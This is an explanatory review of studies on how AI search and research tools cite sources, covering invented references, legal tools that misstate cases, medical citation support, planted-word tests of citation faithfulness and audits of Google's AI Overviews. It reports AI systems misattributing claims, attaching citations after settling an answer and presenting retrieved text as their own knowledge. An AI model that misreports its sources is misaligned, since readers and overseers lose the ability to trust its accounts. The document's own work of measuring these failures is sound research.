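Search removes most invented references, because the model can copy the details from a result instead of recalling them. In an early test on medical questions, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time. The researchers wrote in a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the problem went away when the model searched first. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the study of deep research agents, 12 of 14 models gave working links for more than 94% of their citations.

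A product with search can still invent web addresses. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search assistants for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. The testers gave each assistant excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, often even when it had identified the right article. This suggests that it was making up addresses instead of copying them.

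That test measured whether the assistants could trace a text to its source, so it doesn't show how often claims in ordinary answers are false or unsupported. It was also hard on the assistants because some publishers had blocked them from reading their sites, and the right response to excerpts from those sites was to decline. These products have changed a great deal since early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to their current performance.

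*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a much lower rate of invented references. Three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, worked on unsolved biomedical research questions with access to ten scientific databases. Of the 4,863 citations they gave, about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that did not exist. Most of GLM-5.1's invented identifiers were clinical trial registration numbers, which the model supplied from memory.

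It is hard to check whether a reference exists. Jeong's first count overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold, because the databases sometimes rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and the software recorded those papers as missing. Likewise, a link counted as broken in any of these studies may point to a page that has moved or a site that blocks automated visitors.

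An invented reference can also be mistaken for a real source that does not support the claim. PubMed numbers its records roughly in order, so most eight-digit numbers up to the latest one belong to some paper. A made-up PubMed number will therefore usually match a real record and pass the existence check. DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of one large set of questions without using any tools, yet 99.8% of its identifiers were real. Some of what Jeong counts as citations to the wrong paper may be invented references that happened to match a real record.

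### Ways to misreport a real source

The simplest failure is citing the wrong paper. In one of Jeong's examples, a model answered a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines by stating that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. It cited a PubMed number that belongs to an eye study that does not mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so the claim was true, but the cited paper did not support it.

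Other failures are harder to see because the source is on the right subject. The best examples come from law. After a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal publishers advertised research tools that they said would avoid the problem by retrieving documents from their own databases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools in spring 2024 and reviewed the answers by hand.

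Sometimes a tool added invented text to a real source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made up a paragraph and attributed it to Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules. The paragraph stated that certain filing deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late filing. That claim is probably false too, since the Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a related rule.

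Lexis+ AI sometimes left out the most important part of a case it cited. It answered one question by describing a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, citing *Byrd v. State*. The decision discusses that law, but the answer didn't mention that the court struck it down.

A tool could also merge two sources. The California case *Arturo D.* had allowed police without a warrant to search a car for a driver's identity documents if the driver failed to produce them. The state's Supreme Court overturned that rule in *People v. Lopez*. Lexis+ AI presented the old rule as current law and cited *Lopez* for it, so the cited decision contradicts the answer.

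Court decisions are especially easy to misreport because they describe positions that the court doesn't hold. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online world Second Life, the court described the company's announcement that it would recognize its users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool reported the company's position as the court's own. In four other examples, the same tool's answer stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

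A reader who follows the link to the eye study will notice the mistake at once, but to catch the error about *Byrd v. State*, they have to read far enough to learn how the case ended. Magesh and colleagues argue that errors like the one about *Byrd* may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to catch. Jeong hypothesizes something similar about real papers cited for the wrong claims. Neither study tested whether readers notice these errors.

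### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that it misinterprets or that does not apply. They give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is misgrounded or contains any false information. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%.

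The percentages therefore mix truth and support, and don't show how many answers were false. They also apply to whole answers, so a long answer has more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which may explain part of the difference. The standard is also stricter than support alone. If an answer accurately describes a case that has since been overruled, the case supports the answer, but a lawyer can't rely on it.

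*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether the cited sources support the statements in medical answers. Its program, SourceCheckup, writes medical questions, splits each model's answer into single statements and has a judge model compare them with the cited sources. In the 2024 version, the judge agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. The final study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. The best-known figures are for GPT-4o with web search. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement.

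Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were. If answers were of similar length, about 60% of the statements in the remaining answers lacked support. A single bad retrieval could cause this by leaving a whole answer without a suitable source. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to doubt the others in the same answer.

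In Jeong's study, the judge model rated 15.9% of the 4,649 citations to real records as not supporting their claims at all. With a second judge from a different company, the rate was 10.6%. The judges saw only titles and abstracts, but the rate was similar, at 16.1%, in a sample of 149 judged on the full text. A few non-experts who checked some of the verdicts flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and their agreement with the judges was only fair to moderate. The true rate could therefore be lower than either judge's figure.

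The 15.9% failure rate is also lenient, because it excludes the 46.7% of citations that the judge rated as giving only partial support. The remaining 37.4% fully supported their claims. Counting partial support as failure, as most measures of citation recall do, would raise the failure rate to 63%. The difference comes entirely from the definition, so failure rates from different studies are hard to compare unless they treat partial support the same way, and none of them measures how many claims were false.

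Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for the questions. Nearly all of the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% don't support the claims they are cited for. A benchmark that treated such answers as correct would reward other models for copying the same bad citations. Fan and colleagues' two-level check found a similar pattern in their test of difficult questions, where most of the failures that remained with search involved real works.

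### Whether more searching makes citations worse

*Cited but Not Verified* checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Pages cited by Claude Opus 4.5 were on topic 96% of the time but supported the claim only 77% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 94% and 48%.

The researchers then limited how many tool calls (searches or reads) GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, and raised the limit in steps from 2 to 150.

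| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, citations that support the claim (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, citations that support the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers conclude that too much material makes the models less accurate about what each page contains, though they still find suitable pages.

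That is plausible, but the way the software assigned citations could also produce a decline. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an agent writes four sentences of its own analysis and then a fifth with a statistic and a source. The software checks the source against all five, so the citation can fail for the first four even though the agent reported the statistic correctly.

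The software also compares each sentence with only one source at a time. The earlier sentence about George Harrison's age, which needed two pages to support it fully, would probably fail against each. An agent that has read more pages is likely to combine them more often, and may also write longer passages between citations. Its score would then fall even if it reported every page accurately.

The researchers also don't state how much of each page they gave the judge for the check on support. For the check on topic, they cut pages to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. If they did the same for support, the judge would have failed accurate claims that came from further down a long page.

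The size of the drop is also uncertain. The starting figures of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from samples as small as 11 out of 14 citations and 8 out of 10. GPT-5.4's low of 16.7% is far below its 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls. Opus's decline is smaller but steadier, and it mostly stops after 50 calls.

The experiment varied only the limit on tool calls, so it can't separate the effect of too much material from the effects of longer reports, harder claims or sentences that draw on several sources. A better test would have a model write a short answer from the same few relevant pages, with and without dozens of other pages in its input. The results are a reason to check long research reports more carefully, but they don't show that an agent should read less. They also don't show that reports based on more searching contained more false claims, because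 the researchers measured only whether the cited sources supported the claims.

### How often human authors misquote their sources

People misreport sources too, and medical researchers have counted these errors since the 1980s. They call it a quotation error when the cited source doesn't support what an author attributes to it, even if the author paraphrased. In one minor error, an author wrote of 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, authors cited sources for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, although those sources never mentioned the condition.

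Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major error. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It estimates the total error rate at 16.9% and the major error rate at 8.0%.

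The lower figures reflect a change in method, not more careful authors. Some studies report only how many references they checked, but authors often cite the same reference several times, so the update estimates the number of quotations. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same correction to the original 28 studies, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate over nearly four decades.

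The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all predate ChatGPT and fairly represent what authors did without it. In Jeong's audit, the closest match for major errors is the share of citations that gave no support at all, which was 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge. Both figures are higher than the human average of 8.0% but well within the range for individual groups of authors, since Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find anything from 2% to 26%.

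The models look worse on a stricter standard. About 83% of the human quotations had no error of any kind, while only 37% of the citations in Jeong's audit fully supported their claims. For GPT-4o with search, about 70% of statements had support. But in none of these studies did the same judges assess both human and model citations. The biomedical questions were also unsolved, so there may be no source that settles them. A language model may also be quicker than a person to call support partial.

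The gap is much wider for invented references. In the conference papers that Xu and colleagues checked, about 1 reference in 3,600 was untraceable, even though some authors must have used AI. The rate was about 1 in 140 for Jeong's models with database access, and 1 in 2 for models asked to produce lists of references, mostly from memory. Authors usually copy references from a database or another paper, which can introduce a wrong title but seldom a work that never existed. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference details without checking them, and 17% of those who used AI said they had cited papers it suggested without reading them.

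## Citations attached after the answer is settled

A language model can answer from memory that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, and then cite whichever retrieved passage agrees. The citation is correct because the passage supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model didn't use the passage to reach it.

### Testing whether an answer depended on its source

The basic test, as in the example of George Harrison's birth year, is to change or remove the cited document, keep everything else fixed and ask the question again. If the answer changes, it probably depended on the document.

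Removing any material can disrupt an answer, so a good test also measures the effect of removing uncited material. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), which tests agents that search a network of linked information, compares removing the cited items with removing the same number of uncited ones. Only the accuracy lost beyond that caused by removing uncited items counts as evidence that the cited items mattered.

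An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the cited passage the first time and got the same fact from another passage, or from memory, the second time. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how much this weakens the test in six models. The researchers removed a passage, recorded how much less likely the model became to produce the claim, and used the drop to tell used sources from unused ones. This method ranked a used source above an unused one between 54.1% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

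Some systems do depend on their sources. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that reads a paper in full before answering, and tests it on 50 questions that each depend on a single paper. When the researchers removed those papers from the collection, accuracy fell to 4%. The assistant declined 80–89% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the underlying model. But these questions were about details that a model is unlikely to have memorized, so the result may not carry over to well-known facts.

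### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues used a different test. They reasoned that adding an irrelevant document should not affect a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the company Cohere had built to answer from retrieved documents. The experiment had four steps:

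1. The model answered real search questions from five short Wikipedia passages each. It attached its citations to short phrases, such as "Carl Weathers".
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase to the end of a passage that did not support it. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They put the doctored passage among the others and asked the question again.
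4. If the new answer contained the same phrase, they checked whether it cited the doctored passage for it.

In the *Rocky* example, the model named Carl Weathers again and cited the two passages it had cited before, plus the one about Nixon.

| Passage that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase appeared again | Doctored passage cited for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage from another search | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
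| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The often-repeated figure that "up to 57%" of citations are unfaithful comes from this table, which first appeared in the December 2024 preprint by Wallat and colleagues and again in the version published in July 2025. The two versions have slightly different titles, and later papers cite one or the other, but both report the same experiment.

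The abstracts of both versions describe the figure as a share of citations, but the conclusion of the published version more precisely describes it as a share of the planted phrases. The figure is the highest of three rates for one model, and it leaves out trials in which the phrase did not appear again. Across all 702 trials, the rate is 39%. The experiment did not measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

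The experiment shows that the model chose citations partly by matching words, but not that its answers came from memory. The model may have learned about Carl Weathers from the two good passages and then added the bad one because it contained his name. A model could also answer everything from memory, then read well enough to ignore every planted phrase and cite only passages that supported its answers. It would get a perfect score on this test even though all its citations were unfaithful.

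The 57% rate may also include passages that came close to supporting the answer. For example, a passage about the *Rocky* films with "Carl Weathers" added at the end is better evidence than a speech by Nixon. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the doctored passage, and it produced the phrase in 14–21% of cases. When given only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in at least 30% of cases but always fewer than half. They conclude that most of the doctored passages did not contain the claim. That is probably right, but the check is not very precise, since even the originally cited passages failed it more than half the time.

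### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a stricter format. They tested a base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three search agents that other groups had trained from it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The training rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. They wanted to know whether learning to answer correctly had also made the agents' citations more faithful.

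Each sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite a doctored passage only by dropping the original. In one example, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, which, like the Nixon passage, doesn't support the claim. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opened that passage would find the claim's wording there and be reassured. A careful reader probably wouldn't be, since the four added words don't mention the role or the film.

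Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. Editing the passages might change a citation for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they calculated

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | words not planted)

In the main version, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Without the planted words, the input is the same as in the first run, and the model was set to produce the same output for the same input, so the control rate is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. For random passages, the control rate was only 0.2%.

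The control mattered most when the model had already cited the passage for a different sentence. If any citation to that passage counts, the rate is 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages that the model was already citing. The 79–90% rate with planted words is therefore not evidence that the words attracted citations. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only citations for the claim in question.

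The table gives the attributable rates for the main version, in percent of claims.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the base model as giving roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but including QAMPARI brings it closer to one in eight. On RAGTruth, the rate is about one in 35. The researchers couldn't tell whether the web text or the longer answers explained the lower rate.

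All these rates are well below 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every trial, so 39% is the fairer comparison. Allowing only one citation per sentence probably lowered the rate further, since the Carl Weathers answer would have counted as faithful if the model had been limited to one passage and had kept a good one. The models also differ.

None of the three agents was reliably better than the base model. The differences ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher, and the only statistically significant one was a 3-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents probably did not improve reliably because their rewards did not depend on citations. An agent that answered correctly was not penalized for citing the wrong passage. Developers can design rewards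 that score citations too.

These results apply only to agents that are not searching. To compare the models fairly, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. The required format was also unfamiliar to the agents, and Search-R1 declined 52% of the QAMPARI questions. Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible reading of their results, that a model that cited the doctored passage may have been following instructions clumsily. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the planted words were in the doctored one.

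It is uncertain whether much larger models behave the same way. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific documents per question, some irrelevant. About 90% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited, and all of those Claude cited, were on the organizers' list of relevant documents. But a judge model rated only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's as supported by the cited documents. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 74% when given selected excerpts.

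Michaels and Johnson conclude that the larger models answered mostly from memory. This is plausible because about 45% of the claims in both models' answers had no support in any of the ten documents. But a model can also make an unsupported claim by misreading a document or inferring something from it, and it can make a supported one from memory. The researchers didn't remove or change any documents, so they measured support, not faithfulness. They also used only 47 questions and one judge model, and they hadn't checked its verdicts against people's.

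### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to use a model's internal activity while it writes to work out which documents its answer came from, instead of asking the model to cite them. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and most of the research uses small models that anyone can download.

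van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to cite. The activity at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark a name that it has already seen in the document. The activity at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected.

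The researchers suggest that the model uses shallow cues, such as matching names, to decide whether to cite, and that it may do this in parallel with producing the answer. This would explain why planted words work. However, the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test how shallow the process is. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that citing and answering are separate processes.

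Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to detect bad citations from internal activity in two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They took four measurements at the moment the model wrote a citation number:

- how closely the model's internal state matched the parts of the documents it was attending to
- how much attention it paid to the very first token of its input, which seems to help it combine information
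- how strongly the layers that store learned knowledge changed its internal state
- whether those layers and the attention layers pushed that state in the same direction

A simple classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the cited document supported the claim. FACTUM is therefore designed to detect unsupported citations, which are not necessarily unfaithful. A citation counts as correct if the document supports the answer, even if the model answered from memory and added the citation to fit.

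The classifier for the larger model scored 0.737 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. It caught 69% of the unsupported citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported, so most warnings based on it would be wrong. It still did better than flagging at random, which would have been right about 19% of the time, the share of all citations that were unsupported.

Stored knowledge contributed more strongly to correct citations than to unsupported ones. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model using its memory to confirm what it reads. But a model that has stored a fact would also match it more easily to a passage that agrees, which is how unfaithful citations could arise. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations from their measurements because they didn't test what happened to the answer without the document.

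### Citing the model's own memory

Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as its source. Similarly, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite their own knowledge and give a confidence score for it. When asked for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed, the model can cite a retrieved document for the signing in the Netherlands. It then writes from memory that the capital is Amsterdam and cites its own knowledge, with a confidence of, say, 0.8.

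Training the model to cite its own memory worked fairly well when the documents lacked the answer but the model had learned it. Llama 3.1 70B answered 76% of these questions correctly after training, compared with 57% when given only instructions and examples. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. The training used selected high-quality answers, so the gain in accuracy may not come from citing memory itself.

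A label like this can also be unfaithful. When the models could not answer a question from memory, they sometimes rewrote a retrieved document and presented it as their own knowledge, which Shen and colleagues call plagiarism. After training, the plagiarism rate was 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the larger one.

### Whether readers should care

Adding a citation after the model has chosen its answer seems harmless if the cited page supports the claim and one authoritative page can settle the question, as with the wording of a law. The reader can check the page and doesn't need to know how the model found it. People often write from memory and look up the reference afterwards. A doctor who knows a dose by heart may open the guideline only to copy its title into a leaflet, and few people would call that reference dishonest. Wikipedia likewise asks for a published source,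 however the editor came to know the fact.

The objection is weaker when sources change, because an answer from memory may not change with them. Suppose a hospital adds a new dosing guideline to the collection its AI assistant searches, but the assistant keeps giving the old dose. If the hospital has deleted the old guideline, the assistant will have no source to cite for that dose, and a check that sources support the answer should catch the mistake. But if the old guideline is still in the collection, the assistant can cite it, and the outdated answer will pass the check.

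It is also weaker when sources disagree, because searching for agreement hides the contrary evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers from memory are right 70% of the time. When an answer is right, each relevant page has a 90% chance of agreeing with it. When it is wrong, each page has a 30% chance. If the software picks one page without regard to the answer and the page agrees, the chance that the answer is right becomes

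(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

Now suppose the software looks through ten pages for one that agrees. It will almost always find one if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it will still find one 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰, assuming the pages are independent). The chance that the answer is right is then

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.97) ≈ 0.71

The reader sees one supporting page in both cases, but it should raise their confidence from 70% to about 88% in the first case and to only 71% in the second.

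Faithful citations don't fully solve this problem, because a model can base its answer on the pages it read and still have chosen those pages badly. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that what an agent finds early affects what it searches for next and when it stops. Its report can then be based on a selective sample even if every citation is correct. The paper introduces a correction for how likely the agent was to select each document. On questions from systematic reviews, the corrected estimate of the evidence's direction was 39% less sensitive to the order of the search results than a plain average of the documents read. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related problem by giving some agents a wrong hypothesis at the start and comparing their searches and answers with those of agents that started without one.

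For a disputed question, a reader needs to know how many of the pages that the model found disagree with its answer. Neither a support score nor a faithfulness test includes that number.

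## Whether better-supported answers are more often true

Checking support is a good substitute for checking truth only if well-supported answers are right more often than poorly supported ones. Three audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the cited summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and two of them measured both truth and support.

### A model update that raised accuracy and lowered support

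The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI overviews on 4,326 short factual questions for the New York Times. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the overviews were accurate in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi assessed whether overviews were true and whether their citations supported them. For each question, a program took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages that its citations linked to. GPT-5 assessed truth by comparing the overview with a reference answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim. An overview counted as correct if it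 answered the question correctly, even if it got another detail wrong, but it counted as fully supported only if every claim had support.

Oumi checked support only for overviews in which every citation linked to a particular passage that the program could find. Gemini 3 had 1,609 such overviews, and both models had one for 158 questions. The table gives the results for those 158 questions.

| Result | Gemini 2 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) |
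|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52 | 38 |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37 | 56 |
| Incorrect | 11 | 6 |

Webb's charts show the 37% and 56% as shares of all the overviews, so correct and fully supported overviews fell from 52 to 38 in 100. Among correct overviews only, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. The newspaper article instead presents the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct overviews. Combined with the accuracy figures, that would mean correct and fully supported overviews fell from about 54 to about 40 in 100.

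The 14-point drop amounts to about 22 overviews, probably more than chance would produce. It could have causes other than Gemini 3 misreading its sources more often. Webb acknowledges that the model may have used text outside the linked passages, so a claim taken from the next paragraph of a cited page would count as unsupported. Longer overviews could also lower the figure, because each extra claim could be unsupported.

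Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" because its questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that contains some wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google also objected to using one AI to grade another, in a statement to Ortiz (2026) for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. Webb replies that Oumi checked both AI judges by hand, and that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made.

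Wrong reference answers would affect both rounds, so they don't easily explain a change between them. Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". Accuracy on ordinary searches is probably higher than 91%.

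Oumi's reply about the judges is less convincing. Webb bases the error rates for HallOumi++ on only 25 correct overviews, and Oumi had not released the model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Oumi also benefits when people worry about unsupported answers, because it sells a platform for building models of this kind, which Webb's post advertises.

Oumi's figures also allow a rough test of whether support predicts truth. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 842 were correct but had an unsupported claim, and 137 were incorrect. At least 86% of the overviews with an unsupported claim were therefore correct (842 out of 979, if all 137 incorrect overviews also had one). The share for fully supported overviews could be anywhere from 82% to 100%, because Webb doesn't report how many of the incorrect overviews were fully supported.

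The claim-level figures, which are more informative, show that support was a weak sign of a correct answer. About 68% of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about 50% in incorrect ones. But 94% of supported claims appeared in overviews that answered the question correctly, and so did 88% of unsupported claims.

Some wrong answers misreport their sources, and checking them against those sources catches the errors. When the testers asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Checking helps less when the sources are wrong or disagree. Another overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986 and cited a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

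An unsupported answer is often right because the model learned the fact in training. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search gave wrong information 28% of the time. If it does about as well on these questions, it can answer most of them correctly without search, whatever the overview cites.

### Support and physicians' scores on health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) ran a larger test on harder questions. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and got 3,474 usable overviews. Physicians had written criteria for each question, with points for content a good answer should contain and penalties for content it should avoid. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed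 one.

GPT-4.1 graded whether each overview met each criterion. An overview's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible. The average score was 39.3% on the accuracy and completeness criteria combined.

To measure support, the researchers used the public version of HallOumi. It checked each paragraph or bullet point against the pages cited for it and found that 47.1% of the cited statements had support. Human coders who reviewed 100 of the statements were more lenient. HallOumi recognized 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers used these rates to correct the result:

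corrected support = (observed support + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

About 43% of the cited statements therefore lacked support. The correction was calibrated on only 100 statements, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%. In one example, none of the pages cited in an overview contained its advice that a parent keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

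Agnoli and colleagues then ranked the overviews by support and by score and measured how closely the two rankings matched using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was .01 for the combined score, .01 for accuracy alone and −.04 for completeness alone. The 320 overviews that cited nothing averaged 40.4%, and those with citations averaged 39.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

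The researchers offer three explanations, which could all be partly right:

- The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so an overview can repeat them accurately and still lose points.
- Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it retrieved.
- The citations may be unfaithful, added to fit an answer already settled.

Their data can't distinguish these explanations, and the scoring suggests another explanation. When overviews lost points for accuracy, 89% of those points were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so even the accuracy score mostly measures coverage. An overview could make four true, well-supported statements and still score badly because the physicians had wanted ten. Comparing support with stated errors alone would be a better test of truth. Such errors were common enough to study. For some overviews, physicians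 had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained such a claim.

The two measures also cover different text. GPT-4.1 graded the whole overview, but the support rate covers only about half of its statements. The rest were uncited, were headings or conversational text, or cited pages that the researchers couldn't read. An overview could therefore get most of its points from statements that HallOumi never scored. Errors by either judge would weaken the correlation further, but would probably not hide a strong one completely.

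HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, so the researchers repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer and found a ρ of .06. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to help a reader, because support would account for less than half a percent of the variation in the rankings.

### Why a correlation can't show what citing does

Both comparisons are between answers to different questions. Google's system left out citations more often when a question was long, complex or risky, and those features also affect the score. Overviews for high-risk questions scored higher than others (52.4%, against 26.7% for low-risk questions), largely because those questions included emergencies, where the overview earned points for telling the person to get care. By a rough calculation from the published rates, high-risk questions account for 37% of the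 uncited overviews and 18% of the cited ones.

This could hide a real benefit. Suppose, with invented scores, that citing adds 5 points to any answer. High-risk questions score 60 without citations and 65 with them, and all others score 30 without and 35 with. The averages are then

uncited: 0.37 × 60 + 0.63 × 30 = 41.1

cited: 0.18 × 65 + 0.82 × 35 = 40.4

The cited overviews look slightly worse, although citing improved every answer. Differences between questions could hide harm from citing, too. Uncited overviews were also more common for complex questions, which scored much lower than simple ones.

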